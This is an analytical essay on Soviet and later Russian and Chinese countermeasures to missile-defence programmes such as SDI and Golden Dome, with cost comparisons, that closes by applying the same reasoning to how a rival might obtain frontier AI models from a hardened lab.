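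A missile that burns out faster carries less payload. Studies for the US Defense Department found that a missile the size of the MX could burn out in under a minute, at a height of 80 to 90 kilometres, if its designers accepted 25 per cent less payload. The attacker would then need a third more missiles to deliver the same load, while the defender in the illustration would need about 49 times as many satellites. A burn of 100 seconds would presumably reduce the payload by less than a quarter.

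Building such a missile would still have been a large job. American intelligence agencies thought a concerted Soviet effort could get burn times below 100 to 125 seconds within five to seven years. The CIA expected this to require a new rocket motor, a different type of fuel and a faster final stage for releasing the warheads, and possibly to reduce payload or accuracy. In 1987 it had no evidence that anyone was developing a fast-burning missile to counter SDI, though Soviet burn times were already falling as rocketry improved. Fast-burning missiles were not necessarily cheap, either. American designers estimated that a small one with a single warhead would cost $10 million to $15 million, two to three times as much per warhead as the MX.

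The atmosphere also protects a missile that burns out early. Garwin and Pike explained in *History and current debate* (1984) that below about 80 kilometres, the air would absorb the beam of an X-ray laser, a proposed weapon powered by a nuclear explosion. The air would also strip the electrons from a beam of hydrogen atoms, and the Earth's magnetic field would then pull the beam off target.

### Tougher missiles and more of them

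Many of the lasers that SDI studied would have destroyed a missile by heating its skin until it failed. Protivodeystviye included two ways of delaying this. The first was to cover the missile's body with a layer of heat-absorbing material. American designers of a hardened missile assumed a layer of 10 kilograms per square metre, which adds to the weight the engines have to lift. The second was to rotate the missile, so that a wide beam would heat every side in turn instead of only the side facing it. Because a cylinder's circumference is about 3.1 times its width, fast rotation cuts the average heating to about a third of what the spot nearest the laser would otherwise receive.

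Both measures lengthen the time a laser must spend on each missile, though neither makes a missile immune. A laser has only a couple of minutes to share among all its targets. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on technical questions, worked through an example of an imaginary shield of 160 lasers facing 1,400 Soviet missiles. At a range of 2,000 kilometres, each laser needed five seconds to destroy a spinning missile. One laser could therefore destroy 30 missiles in the 150 seconds left in the boost phase, and the five lasers overhead at any moment could destroy 150. A coating that doubled the heat each missile could take would cut that to 75. To get back to 150, the defender would have to double the whole fleet to 320 lasers, because most of them would be over other parts of the world at any moment.

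Garwin and Pike also listed simpler countermeasures, such as smoke or reflecting foils to hide the missile's exact position, and dummy rockets without warheads or silos. But a convincing dummy has to burn as hot as a real missile, which makes it expensive. Rotating the missile is useless against an X-ray laser, which delivers all its energy in one pulse, and neither rotation nor a coating helps much against a rocket that destroys its target by collision.

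Soviet engineers also studied a more radical idea, the "modular missile", which they expected to help against collision weapons as well as X-ray and chemical lasers. An ordinary missile has one second stage on top of its first. The modular R-36M2 would have had eight, and a modular version of the newer RT-23UTTH between five and ten. Once the first stage had finished, the missile would have split into smaller powered rockets. A single hit at that point would have destroyed roughly an eighth of the R-36M2's warheads instead of all of them. The Soviet Union had about 300 heavy missiles in this family, so the shield would have faced some 2,400 targets instead of 300.

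Podvig found the idea on posters in Kataev's papers. According to the project's own estimates, the change would greatly improve a missile's chance of getting through and would not significantly reduce its payload. The payload estimate deserves some caution because eight sets of engines and guidance normally weigh more than one, and nobody built the missile.

Part of the programme aimed to protect missiles on the ground, since each one that survived a first strike would be another for the shield to stop. Planners proposed R-36M2 silos that could withstand a pressure of 300 atmospheres, and a set of shelters among which the RT-23UTTH could be hidden. They also considered placing silos for small missiles only 0.5 to 1 kilometre apart, instead of the usual 6 to 10. Close spacing also helps against orbiting weapons, because fewer satellites are in range of a small area at any one time.

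### Warheads among decoys

In space, a balloon and a warhead follow the same path because there is no air to slow the lighter one. An attacker can therefore surround each warhead with light decoys that resemble it to radar and infrared sensors. A defender who cannot tell them apart has to shoot at everything.

The Office of Technology Assessment's hypothetical attack included what it called a very modest number of decoys. Each of the 1,400 missiles carried ten warheads, and each warhead travelled with nine light replicas, for a total of 14,000 warheads and 126,000 replicas. Even if the boost-phase weapons stopped 90 per cent of the missiles, 1,400 warheads and 12,600 replicas would reach midcourse, and the defender would need 14,000 interceptors to meet them. Each of two bases would need that many, because the Soviet Union might aim the whole attack at one half of the country. The defender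 would therefore have to buy 28,000 interceptors, or twenty for each of the 1,400 warheads.

Protivodeystviye included new decoys of this kind, as well as warheads that could manoeuvre or glide. Once the missile's engines stop, an ordinary warhead coasts along a path that a computer can soon predict. A manoeuvring warhead leaves that path, and an interceptor already on its way may be unable to follow. A gliding vehicle spends little of its flight on such a path. It flies mostly in the upper atmosphere, where it can turn and where interceptors and sensors designed for space may not work against it.

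The gliding vehicle belonged to a missile project called Albatros, which joined the Soviet plans in February 1987. The cheap response had industry lobbyists too. NPO Mashinostroyeniya, which designed Albatros, was the only Soviet missile bureau without an intercontinental missile in development, and Podvig describes the project as its way to get one. The bureau wanted a new missile that could operate from silos, trucks and movable shelters, which was much more ambitious than adding balloon decoys to an old one. The missile failed to win approval and the government cancelled it in September 1989, but work on the glider continued.

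### Attacks on the satellites

The third approach was to destroy the shield's satellites. The Soviet Union was developing several anti-satellite weapons, which differed mainly in how quickly and how high they could strike.

| System | How it would attack | Reach | Flight tests planned for | Programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IS-MU | An interceptor enters orbit and manoeuvres to its target | Up to about 2,300 km in tests of earlier versions | 1987–88 | Kontseptsiya-R |
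| Kontakt | A MiG-31 fighter launches a rocket | 600 km | 1989 | Kontseptsiya-R |
| Amulet | Moscow's missile defence fires a non-nuclear interceptor | Low orbits | Mid-1990s | Kontseptsiya-R |
| Naryad-V | A silo-based UR-100NUTTH missile launches an interceptor | A few hundred to 35,000 km | 1987 | SK-1000 |
| Kamin | A space mine waits in orbit near its target | Depends on its orbit | 1992 | SK-1000 |

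IS-MU was an upgrade of a weapon with a mixed record. Garwin and Pike counted 20 tests of the earlier versions. The radar-guided versions succeeded in 10 of 14, and those with a newer, perhaps optical, sensor succeeded in at most one of six. The interceptor could launch only when its target's orbit passed near the launch site, which might mean waiting up to a day, and it then took between 45 minutes and several hours to arrive. The CIA expected a weapon of this type to be the least effective of the near-term options, because American satellites would have time to move away or shoot back.

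Naryad-V was more capable. Its interceptors would go up on ordinary silo-based missiles, so the Soviet Union could launch many at once, and officials at one point discussed as many as a hundred. But the Soviets estimated that an interceptor would take between 30 minutes and 7 hours to reach its target, while a missile takes about half an hour to fly between the two countries. An attack on the highest satellites would therefore have to begin hours before the launch of the missiles aimed at the United States, which would give the Americans warning.

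A space mine avoids the delay. It is a small satellite that stays within lethal range of its target in peacetime and explodes on command. Garwin and Pike thought existing technology was good enough to build one, and considered vulnerability to such mines the ultimate problem for any defence in orbit. They noted that even Edward Teller, a physicist who advocated missile defence, said satellites were "costly to put up and cheap to shoot down".

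This is worse for the defender because a satellite in low orbit spends most of its time over the wrong part of the Earth, which engineers call the absentee problem. In the Office of Technology Assessment's example, the defender needed 28 X-ray lasers over the Soviet silos at any moment and therefore about 900 in orbit, or 32 for each one in position. Keeping one spare laser permanently in position would mean buying another 32. An attacker who wanted to open a gap only had to destroy the lasers overhead, though the attack would need good timing because the gap would close as other satellites arrived.

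### What the Soviet figures cover

The most striking evidence that the countermeasures were cheap is a Soviet estimate in Kataev's papers. By that estimate, all of Kontseptsiya-R would cost about 5 per cent as much as D-20, the programme of ground-based defences, and less than 1 per cent as much as SK-1000, the programme of space weapons.

Podvig warns that estimates of the cost of Soviet military programmes are very unreliable. Nobody knows how comparable the figures are across programmes or periods. He prefers to judge a programme's size by its deployed hardware and flight tests.

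The two percentages also use different baselines. SK-1000 included launchers and satellites unrelated to missile defence, which makes the percentage based on it smaller. If both percentages are right, SK-1000 cost more than five times as much as D-20. The percentage based on D-20 is probably more informative, since D-20 consisted mostly of missile defence.

Kontseptsiya-R did not include all the countermeasures. Naryad-V and the Kamin space mines were part of SK-1000, the expensive programme, because a different ministry was developing them. The figures also leave out Protivodeystviye, with its new engines, decoys and modular missiles. The figures suggest that a few anti-satellite weapons based on existing designs cost much less than a Soviet shield would have, but they don't show what a complete set of countermeasures would have cost.

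Soviet scientists made a bolder public claim in a 1986 book edited by Velikhov, Sagdeev and Kokoshin, which put the cost of countermeasures at as little as 1 or 2 per cent of the cost of SDI. Besides the measures already described, the book listed scattering debris in the path of satellites, setting off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to blind their sensors, and relying more on cruise missiles. In *The Strategic Defense Initiative in Soviet Planning and Policy*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, Lambeth and Lewis (1988) found the list sophisticated and largely sensible, but thought the cost figure was far too low for anything more than a token response.

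### American estimates

Lambeth and Lewis drew on an unpublished study by their RAND colleague Gregory Hildebrandt. He assumed that the United States would spend $500 billion on a shield with 34,000 interceptors in orbit. He estimated that the Soviet Union would have to spend upwards of 23 billion rubles over two decades to keep any significant ability to penetrate it, while copying the shield would cost between 200 and 400 billion rubles. At the study's rate for space work, half a ruble to the dollar, the American shield would cost about 250 billion rubles, so the countermeasures would cost around a tenth as much as either the American shield or a Soviet copy.

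A tenth is several times the figure in the Soviet book, but it still strongly favours the attacker. Even after spending the money, though, the Soviet Union might have been able to destroy only a fraction of its intended targets. At about 1.2 billion rubles a year, the response would also have cost nearly as much as re-equipping the Soviet air force with MiG-29 fighters.

The CIA estimated the cost of a wider range of responses in 1982 rubles, assuming that Soviet factories would produce existing or nearly finished weapons for ten years.

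| Response | What it would include | Cost in rubles |
|---|---|---|
| Modified missiles against satellites | 200 converted SS-20s and their radars | 3 billion |
| Space mines | 60 nuclear-armed mines in high orbit | 6 billion |
| Large anti-satellite force | 700 to 1,200 new interceptors and their radars | 16 to 25 billion |
| Going round the shield | 320 bombers, their tankers and 7,700 cruise missiles | 33 billion |
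| Limited mixture | Extra missiles and bombers, 200 anti-satellite weapons, 30 mines | Under 35 billion |
| Nationwide Soviet defence | 3,200 ground-based interceptors | 50 billion |
| Overwhelming the shield | Enough new missiles to carry about 11,500 warheads | 73 billion |
| Comprehensive response | Complex new countermeasures and defences | Well over 100 billion |

The CIA concluded that Soviet claims of a quick and cheap answer probably understated the difficulty of anything beyond a limited response. It estimated that if the economy grew by 2.5 per cent a year in the 1990s and defence kept its 15 per cent share, the Soviet Union could spend about 185 billion rubles on countering SDI over the decade, provided it froze all other military spending. If other military spending grew by 2 per cent a year, only about 40 billion would remain, just enough for the limited mixture but not for the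 comprehensive response.

Much of the gap between the CIA's cost estimates and those of the Soviet scientists arises because they priced different measures. The CIA's most expensive countermeasure was buying more missiles, the response Soviet officials had most often threatened. The 1987 programme relied instead on changes to missiles that the Soviet Union was going to replace anyway in the 1990s, so the extra cost was only the difference between an ordinary new missile and a better one. The CIA described decoys and fast-burning engines but didn't price them separately. It also declined to judge whether any of its packages would work, so its figures show what Moscow could have bought but not how much protection each ruble would have provided.

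A cost-exchange ratio requires the cost of one additional missile, which none of these totals gives. The Office of Technology Assessment's example comes closer. Its defences grow in proportion to the Soviet force, so the defences needed for one extra missile can be found by division. For each new Soviet missile with ten warheads, the United States would have to add about two-thirds of an X-ray laser, 20 midcourse interceptors and 100 short-range ones. The office gave no prices, but thought that an arms race on such terms seemed "certain to favor the Soviet side greatly".

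Garwin and Pike reached a similar conclusion with a different calculation. They considered small orbiting rockets that could reach 250 kilometres to either side of their path. A circle of that radius covers about 1/2,500 of the Earth's surface, so they estimated that some 3,000 rockets would have to be in orbit for one to be within reach of a given missile. To counter 100 missiles in one region, the defender would need 300,000 rockets. American designers priced a small fast-burning missile at $10 million to $15 million, so the defender would break even only if each rocket cost about $3,000 to $5,000, including launch.

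That result depends heavily on the range of the rockets. In Hildebrandt's study, a shield of 34,000 interceptors posed a serious problem for the whole Soviet force, while Garwin and Pike called for about nine times as many to counter 100 missiles. Garwin and Pike opposed SDI and chose a case that suited their argument, with missiles already adapted to burn quickly and packed closely together. The defender would do much better against widely scattered missiles with slow engines. Garwin and Pike estimated that a complete defence, including civilian shelters and protection against aircraft, would cost more than $1 trillion, with perhaps $500 billion of that for the part in space.

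### How SDI's supporters replied

Supporters of SDI objected that critics considered one countermeasure at a time. The Heritage Foundation's *Strategic Defense* argued that a layered shield would combine several technologies and so be much more complicated and expensive to counter. The attacker would need a different countermeasure for each layer, and some of them might conflict.

Some of the countermeasures conflict with each other. A missile that burns out at 80 or 90 kilometres escapes several weapons, but the air there is still too thick for releasing light decoys or aiming warheads accurately. It stays exposed for another 10 to 15 seconds of careful work, up to about 110 kilometres. Coatings and faster engines also leave less weight for decoys. The CIA noted that to build as many missiles as possible, the Soviet Union would have to stop modifying them during production, and so give up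 the special decoys that would help them get through. Cruise missiles avoid a shield against ballistic missiles altogether, but they are slow, and the bombers that carry them are vulnerable to ordinary air defences.

Defences could also improve. SDI's managers expected countermeasures, and one of their reports (Reagan Library copy, 2025) has a chapter called "The Responsive Threat". In the earlier illustration, a defender who cut the reaction time from 40 to 20 seconds would need about 3.1 times as many satellites against the faster missile, instead of 5.4. Sensors in space might watch the missile release its decoys and keep track of which objects were real. Satellites might move, carry weapons to defend themselves, or be numerous enough to survive some losses. The CIA accepted that any of these measures would force the Soviet Union to buy more anti-satellite weapons.

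These objections were reasonable, and they probably refute the claim that 1 or 2 per cent of SDI's cost would have been enough. They weaken the broader case for countermeasures less, because an attacker does not have to defeat every layer. The midcourse defence in the Office of Technology Assessment's example had 28,000 interceptors because its designers expected the boost-phase weapons to stop 90 per cent of the missiles. If faster engines and coatings cut that to 50 per cent, 70,000 warheads and decoys would arrive instead of 14,000, and the interceptors would run out even though nobody had done anything to counter them. For this reason the office warned against multiplying the success rates of separate layers. It also pointed out that a three-layer shield should be compared with a two-layer shield of the same cost, since money for a boost-phase defence could buy more interceptors for the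 other layers.

Some new technologies would help the attacker more than the defender. An X-ray laser that worked well enough to defend from orbit would be even better at destroying an orbiting defence. An intense X-ray beam can pass through air by making it transparent. A laser launched from the ground could do this because its beam is still narrow and strong as it leaves the atmosphere. An orbiting laser's beam would spread out before it reached the atmosphere, and the air would absorb it.

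Soviet planners could also wait to see the shield take shape before choosing their countermeasures, while SDI's designers had to prepare for every countermeasure before they knew which ones they would face. *Possible Soviet Responses to the Strategic Defense Initiative* (Lewis 1986) lists hiding the characteristics of Soviet missiles as a response in its own right, along with occasionally revealing a new capability to undermine American confidence. According to Garwin and Pike, the United States had itself spent years developing and testing decoys against a Soviet missile defence, and could leave them off its missiles unless the Soviet Union built one.

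## Did the asymmetric response succeed?

The United States never built the shield, so nobody can be certain that the Soviet countermeasures would have beaten it. They could still have succeeded politically, by giving Soviet leaders the confidence to cut their nuclear forces while SDI continued, or economically, by sparing the country a costly race in space. The political case is fairly good, though weaker than Podvig makes it. The Soviet Union probably did avoid an expensive race, but more because of diplomacy than because anyone had compared the costs.

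### What the engineers tested

The Protivodeystviye measures for missiles never got beyond contingency plans. By 1990 three of the projects meant to counter SDI had reached flight tests. Podvig finds no evidence that Soviet work on beam weapons in space continued after 1987. Competition for money favoured practical, cheap projects.

| Project | Progress by 1991 | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| IS-MU, anti-satellite interceptor | Entered service in April 1991 | Left service in August 1993 |
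| Naryad-V, anti-satellite interceptor | One suborbital test, in November 1990 | Its boost stage became a space booster, Briz-K |
| Kontakt, Kamin and Amulet, anti-satellite weapons | No flight tests of an interceptor or mine | Probably ended soon after the Soviet collapse |
| Albatros gliding vehicle | Two test flights in 1990, another in 1991 | More flights in 1992 and 2004; led to Avangard |
| Universal, a new long-range missile | Prototype ready for flight tests | Became Topol-M, in service from 1997 |

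The IS-MU interceptor survived because of industry lobbying as much as its performance. The Foreign Ministry tried several times in 1989 and 1990 to end the project, hoping to improve its negotiating position. The industry replied that the country would need the weapon to destroy American satellites, or at least as a bargaining chip. The industry won the argument, and the interceptor entered service eight months before the Soviet Union dissolved.

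The technical case therefore rests on calculation. Soviet engineers judged their measures against what they knew of SDI's projected capabilities, and most American calculations also favoured the attacker, but everyone was estimating the performance of weapons that did not exist. A later Russian missile, the air-launched Kinzhal, gives some reason for caution about such estimates. *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (Cole, 2026) says that Russia called it "impossible to intercept" and that Ukraine has since reported intercepting it. Kinzhal faced defences on the ground, not in orbit, so its record does not show whether the plans of 1987 would have worked.

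### How Moscow stopped insisting on limits to SDI

For years Soviet negotiators refused to cut nuclear missiles unless the United States accepted limits on missile defence. Gorbachev dropped this condition in two stages. Early in 1987 he separated SDI from the talks on intermediate-range missiles, which led to the treaty he and Reagan signed in Washington that December. He kept the condition for long-range missiles, the subject of the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START), until 1989.

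Podvig argues that the countermeasure plans gave Soviet leaders the confidence to go ahead. In an earlier article, Podvig (2013) writes that once the leadership had cost estimates, by the summer of 1987, it felt it could drop its opposition to SDI and proceed with the treaty. Gorbachev sounded confident in Washington. When Reagan said that the United States intended to deploy a defence, Gorbachev told him to go ahead, adding, "I think you're wasting money. I don't think it will work."

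The dates make it more plausible that the two countermeasure programmes reassured Gorbachev in the second half of 1987 than in the first. The programmes went to the Defence Council in July, months after he had separated negotiations on intermediate-range missiles from SDI. He may have known roughly what was coming, because military planners were already comparing scenarios in January. He also needed less reassurance to separate the two issues, because SDI chiefly threatened the long-range missiles that would hit the United States. A treaty on intermediate-range missiles would remove the American Pershing IIs from Europe, which was a good bargain for Moscow whether or not SDI worked.

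In a more dramatic explanation, the credit goes to Andrei Sakharov. His ideas had made the Soviet hydrogen bomb possible, but the government banished him from Moscow in 1980 for his political activism. Gorbachev released him in December 1986. In February 1987 Sakharov spoke at a disarmament forum in Moscow with Gorbachev in the audience. Sakharov criticised both SDI and the Soviet insistence on tying cuts in strategic arms to it. A few weeks later Gorbachev separated SDI from the talks on intermediate-range missiles.

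Westwick calls this story mythology. Sakharov had great moral authority, but he had done no nuclear-weapons work since 1968 and had only just returned from nearly seven years in exile. Gorbachev also did not do what Sakharov asked. Sakharov's complaint was about strategic arms, and the Soviet position on those did not change for another two years. A Central Committee decision of 26 February 1987, which Podvig found in the Kataev papers, still called for an agreement on which tests each country could conduct in space. The speech may have made the first step easier to defend, but it cannot explain why Gorbachev stopped there.

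Westwick's own evidence suggests that Soviet opposition to SDI lasted through 1988. The Soviet Union tested an X-ray laser in late 1987, and at the Moscow summit in May 1988 Gorbachev was still objecting that SDI opened the way to weapons that could hit targets on the earth. A study for the American SDI office later found that public Soviet opposition had softened since 1986 but seemed unanimous through 1988. Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, made the decisive retreat in 1989, before a meeting of foreign ministers in Wyoming. He did so without the approval of the "Big Five", the agency heads who usually settled Soviet negotiating positions, including the defence minister and the heads of the KGB and the Military Industrial Commission.

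This is a problem for Podvig's argument. If the countermeasures had persuaded the military and the defence industry that SDI was harmless, Shevardnadze should not have had to bypass them. They might have held out for other reasons, such as keeping something to trade, but Westwick suggests a simpler one, that they feared attack by orbiting lasers. Faster-burning missiles would not have protected airfields or command centres from lasers. Only Kontseptsiya-R, with its anti-satellite weapons, would have helped.

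By 1989 the danger from SDI was receding, for reasons that had little to do with Soviet plans. Washington was reducing its commitment to the programme, American experts had accepted that beam weapons were a long way off, and the programme had moved to small rocket interceptors that could not strike the ground.

The countermeasures probably helped bring about the change in the Soviet position in 1987, because they gave Gorbachev an answer to anyone who objected that reduced forces would be ineffective against a missile shield. They were most useful to him unbuilt. Podvig thinks the nuclear balance would have become less stable if the talks had failed and the Soviet Union had deployed its new missiles and anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet Union took two more years to drop the condition for long-range missiles, and did so only after the American programme had changed.

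### Did SDI force Soviet concessions?

In the rival account, it was SDI that succeeded. On this view, Reagan confronted the Soviet Union with a technological race it could not sustain, and Soviet leaders recognised this, made concessions and eventually accepted defeat. Podvig cites Peter Schweizer's *Victory* (1994) as one example. The Cold War historian John Lewis Gaddis came close to this view when he wrote that SDI "may well have pushed them over the edge".

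Supporters of this account can point to three occasions when Moscow gave ground.

The earliest was the Soviet Union's return to arms talks. Its delegates walked out in late 1983, when American missiles began arriving in Europe, and a year later it agreed to come back. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, gave SDI some of the credit, but Podvig finds that Soviet military and industrial estimates did not consider SDI specifically until about 1985, after the talks had resumed. The Soviet Union had wanted to discuss space weapons from the start, and the United States eventually agreed to include them. Soviet positions on the main issues had not changed since 1983.

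Reykjavik is stronger evidence. Gorbachev offered very deep cuts there if Reagan would confine SDI to the laboratory, which looks like a major concession to stop a programme he feared. In Podvig's reading, Gorbachev wanted the cuts for their own sake, but his defence industry insisted that no reductions were possible while SDI continued. What happened afterwards supports this reading. Gorbachev withdrew the offer when Reagan refused, but later accepted large reductions without any limits on SDI, which he would not have done if he had seen the cuts as a concession for stopping it.

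On the third occasion, Moscow dropped the condition itself. This was a real concession, and Reagan won it by refusing to bargain, but it came as Soviet fear of SDI was falling. If fear had been the cause, Moscow should have conceded the most in 1985 and 1986, when officials were telling Gorbachev that the Americans were years ahead.

Participants disagree, and their memories are poor evidence. Vitaly Shlykov, a department head in Soviet military intelligence, recalled that nobody had considered a practical response to SDI, although the government had approved two large programmes in July 1985. Velikhov called the claim that SDI mattered to the Soviet collapse "a kind of a historic injustice", and Sagdeev called it nonsense, but both had spent the 1980s arguing that the shield would not work. Baklanov, the space industry's leader, said in 1999 that Gorbachev had used the myth of SDI's capabilities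 as a pretext for surrender. Baklanov was hardly neutral, since he had joined the failed coup against Gorbachev in 1991.

Yonas's view is more interesting because, as SDI's first chief scientist, he had every reason to claim credit for the victory. He always felt that the programme had played some part in the end of the Cold War, but he knew how little it had achieved by 1986, and he compared the idea that it brought down the Soviet Union to knocking over a sumo wrestler with a feather. He concluded that the Cold War was already coming to an end and that SDI stood in the way of an agreement to abolish nuclear weapons.

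Yonas does supply one argument for the other side. Shultz told him in 2014 that Gorbachev had been convinced the Americans already had a successful technology. Yonas suspects that some of the exaggeration may have come from a CIA operation that fed false technical information to the Soviet Union. But Gorbachev's fear of a weapon that didn't exist made him refuse a deal at Reykjavik, which is the opposite of what the theory of forced concessions predicts.

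### Did the Soviet Union save any money?

Podvig finds no evidence that SDI, or the Soviet response to it, added substantially to the burden of military spending, because the most expensive projects were already under way before SDI. Yonas quotes a cost of 16.5 billion rubles over 18 years for one of them, the Energiya rocket and Buran shuttle. General Makhmut Gareev, a former deputy head of the Soviet general staff, later wrote that his country had spent tens of times more than the United States on beam weapons and related programmes. Even if he was right, some of that money paid for work in the 1970s, before SDI.

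It is harder to tell whether Soviet leaders feared the cost of a future arms race. Podvig's 2013 article places this expense very far down their list of concerns at the time of Reykjavik. But Yonas quotes Gorbachev warning, before he left for the summit, against being drawn into "an arms race that is beyond our strength" and saying that the Soviet Union would lose it. Podvig's 2013 claim looks too strong given this warning and his own later, longer study, which describes the leadership as extremely concerned about the burden of military spending.

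These positions are compatible if the concern was future spending. Gorbachev could worry about what a race in space would cost in the 1990s even though the 1985 response added very little expense. Work on the matching programme had also wound down before the leadership took up costs. In the records Podvig used, efficiency and the transfer of resources to civilian industry did not become prominent topics until about 1988, after the main decisions on SDI. Skif, the orbital laser, was stopped in 1987 because of its effect on diplomacy.

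Some doubt remains about the whole economic finding because it relies largely on the papers of Kataev, a defence-industry adviser. A consumer-goods planner's files might have given a different impression.

### From Albatros to Avangard

SDI gave Soviet missile designers a new argument for funding, and two of the resulting projects continued after the Soviet Union dissolved. Some of SDI's designers had hoped that the prospect of a shield would instead discourage the Soviet Union from investing in ballistic missiles.

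Topol-M belonged to the generation of missiles that was supposed to carry the countermeasures of 1987, but Podvig does not say which, if any, it carried. It began as the missile half of the Albatros project. The government cancelled the original missile in 1989 and then asked two design bureaus for a simpler, single-warhead missile called Universal. The Yuzhnoye bureau, in Ukraine, was to build a version for silos, and the Moscow Institute of Thermal Technology a version for trucks. Yuzhnoye had a prototype ready for flight by 1991 but never launched it. After the Soviet collapse, the Moscow institute took over the whole project. Russia put the first two Topol-M missiles in silos in 1997 and accepted the first mobile regiment in 2006.

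The gliding vehicle took longer. The Soviet government approved Albatros in 1987, but tests of the vehicle stopped after 1992 and did not resume until February 2004. The United States had left the ABM Treaty less than two years earlier, a step Soviet planners had prepared for. Russian officials presented the 2004 flight as part of their reply to American missile defence, and work continued under the name Project 4202. In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin unveiled the vehicle as Avangard, one of six new weapons that he said would restore Russia's deterrent after the American withdrawal.

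Avangard shows that a country can shelve a countermeasure for decades until it is needed. It is still uncertain whether Avangard works. Cole notes that Russia says it flies at more than 20 times the speed of sound, but that nobody has independently verified its speed or readiness for combat.

Not all of Russia's later counters have been cheap or quick either. The Nuclear Threat Initiative counted at least 13 tests of Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, from 2016, with only two partial successes before an apparently successful long flight in October 2025. An explosion during a test in 2019 killed five people. Satellite images suggest that Sarmat, a heavy missile that can carry Avangard, failed four of its five tests, though images from November 2026 suggest it may finally be entering service.

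### The answers to Golden Dome

In January 2025 President Donald Trump ordered a new layered missile defence, now called Golden Dome, which, like the Strategic Defense Initiative, would place interceptors in orbit. The Pentagon expects it to cost about $185 billion over ten years, while the Congressional Budget Office estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty. The Space Force plans a first test in 2028. Congress is not fully behind the project. A Democratic member of the House Armed Services Committee said in December 2026 that it mattered more to the administration than to the committee's members (Novelly, 2026, *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome*).

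Russia is countering Golden Dome, largely with weapons it already had. Its diplomats have returned to the language of the 1980s. In August 2026 Gennady Gatilov, the Russian envoy in Geneva, said that Golden Dome included offensive strike capabilities (RIA Novosti, *Гатилов усомнился в оборонительном характере "Золотого купола"*, 2026). In October another official told a United Nations committee that the project would allow the United States to use force in space and from space (RIA Novosti, *США планируют развернуть в космосе средства поражения, заявили в МИД*, 2026). Neither report mentions a specific Russian countermeasure.

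Commentators in Moscow have been more direct. Igor Korotchenko, who edits a Russian defence magazine, argued that Golden Dome is primarily meant to intercept missiles from low orbit, and that Russia is therefore testing weapons that fly low and are hard to see. He was referring to Burevestnik, according to Mulko's report for Russian state media, *Эксперт отметил роль ракеты "Буревестник" в обеспечении стратегического баланса* (2026). This is the old idea of evading the defence, but Korotchenko does not speak for the government, and Burevestnik's tests began almost a decade before Golden Dome.

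A more alarming possibility is a nuclear weapon in orbit. German media reported in November 2026 that Western intelligence expected Russia to launch a nuclear-armed satellite, Sputnik-S, by the end of the year. Russia's embassy in Berlin called the reports unfounded, and the German government would not confirm them (Cook, 2026, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*). A nuclear explosion in orbit could damage many satellites at once, so it would be a crude way to counter a shield with thousands of interceptors. It would also endanger Russian and Chinese satellites, and a 1967 treaty forbids stationing nuclear weapons in space. Russia reportedly assembled the satellite several years ago, so Golden Dome probably did not prompt it.

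China's behaviour looks more like the Soviet response of 1985. In October 2026 a Chinese satellite, Shiyan-33, fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, according to three people quoted in a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026). It was the first publicly known test of its kind, and nobody outside China seems to know whether the projectile hit anything.

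On 5 December Admiral Sam Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, confirmed that China had used a weapon from space. He described it as a payload for air and missile defence, and said that China had tried to hide the test behind a launch from the ground. *New Details On China's Orbital Missile Interceptor Test* (Altman, 2026) points out that this leaves open whether the ground-launched missile was a target or only a cover. The tracking company LeoLabs saw slightly unusual behaviour by the satellite on 2 September and 27 October, but told Axios it lacked the evidence to link this clearly to a weapons test.

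If the American account is right, China is developing the same kind of hardware that Golden Dome needs, and it tested an orbital interceptor about two years before Golden Dome's first planned test. China may not have been copying the Americans, since Shiyan-33 went into orbit in March 2026, only fourteen months after Trump's order, and work on the satellite probably began before the order. Like the Soviet ministries in 1985, Chinese developers may already have had a project under way when the American programme gave them a new justification for it.

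China also has the means to attack a shield's satellites. In October the US Defense Intelligence Agency said that China already had several ground-based lasers able to disrupt or damage satellites in low orbit, and might put beam weapons in space by the late 2020s. The state-owned Global Times replied in *US intelligence hypes Chinese, Russian space threats* (Deng, 2026) that Washington was exaggerating the threat to justify its own build-up. The article quoted a Chinese military commentator who compared the United States to a thief crying "stop thief".

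China therefore appears to be both matching the American technology and preparing to counter it, and Shiyan-33 could serve either purpose. A weapon that can hit a missile from orbit could also hit an American satellite, and American officials regard it as a threat to their spacecraft. The number of satellites China launches will be a better guide to its intentions than this test. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation estimates that covering the whole planet would take "thousands and thousands of interceptors". A few dozen would be almost useless as a national shield but could still threaten Golden Dome's satellites.

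## What would be the equivalent choice for a rival facing a hardened AI lab?

A rival that wants a model about as good as the best American one can steal the weights, recruit people who work at the lab, distil the model through paid access, or build its own. It can also try to slow the leader down by sabotage. Each route takes money and time, risks exposure, and can deliver only a certain level of capability, however much the rival spends.

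Hardening a lab slows a rival only if it makes harder the easiest route that could give the rival the capabilities it needs. Making the lab's weights ten times harder to steal would not slow a rival that already had an easier way to get those capabilities.

| Route | What makes up the price | What sets the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights | Skilled hackers, time, the risk of exposure | The stolen model, and the chips available to run it |
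| Recruiting insiders | Finding, paying and protecting people | What those people know or can reach |
| Distillation | Paid access and the computing to train on the answers | How much the answers reveal, and which models the lab sells |
| Domestic substitution | Chips, data centres, power and engineers | The quality of home-made hardware and research |
| Sabotage | The attack itself and the risk of retaliation | Adds nothing to the rival's own models |

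The expected cost of stealing a model depends on how often attempts succeed. If each attempt costs $10 million and one in ten succeeds, the rival should expect to spend $100 million per stolen model. Security that cuts the success rate to one in thirty triples that to $300 million, even though each attempt still costs $10 million.

That may not be enough to stop a government. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes model weights as potentially worth billions of dollars, and a buyer who values them that highly will pay $300 million for them. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND notes that if an attack on an AI project costs very little, there is little reason not to try it, even when the odds of success are minuscule.

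### Two worked examples

The numbers here are invented. Capability is a percentage of the best American model, and the rival needs to reach 80.

| Route | Price | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | $60 million | 85 |
| Stealing weights | $100 million | 100 |
| Recruiting insiders | $250 million | 95 |
| Domestic substitution | $900 million | 90 |

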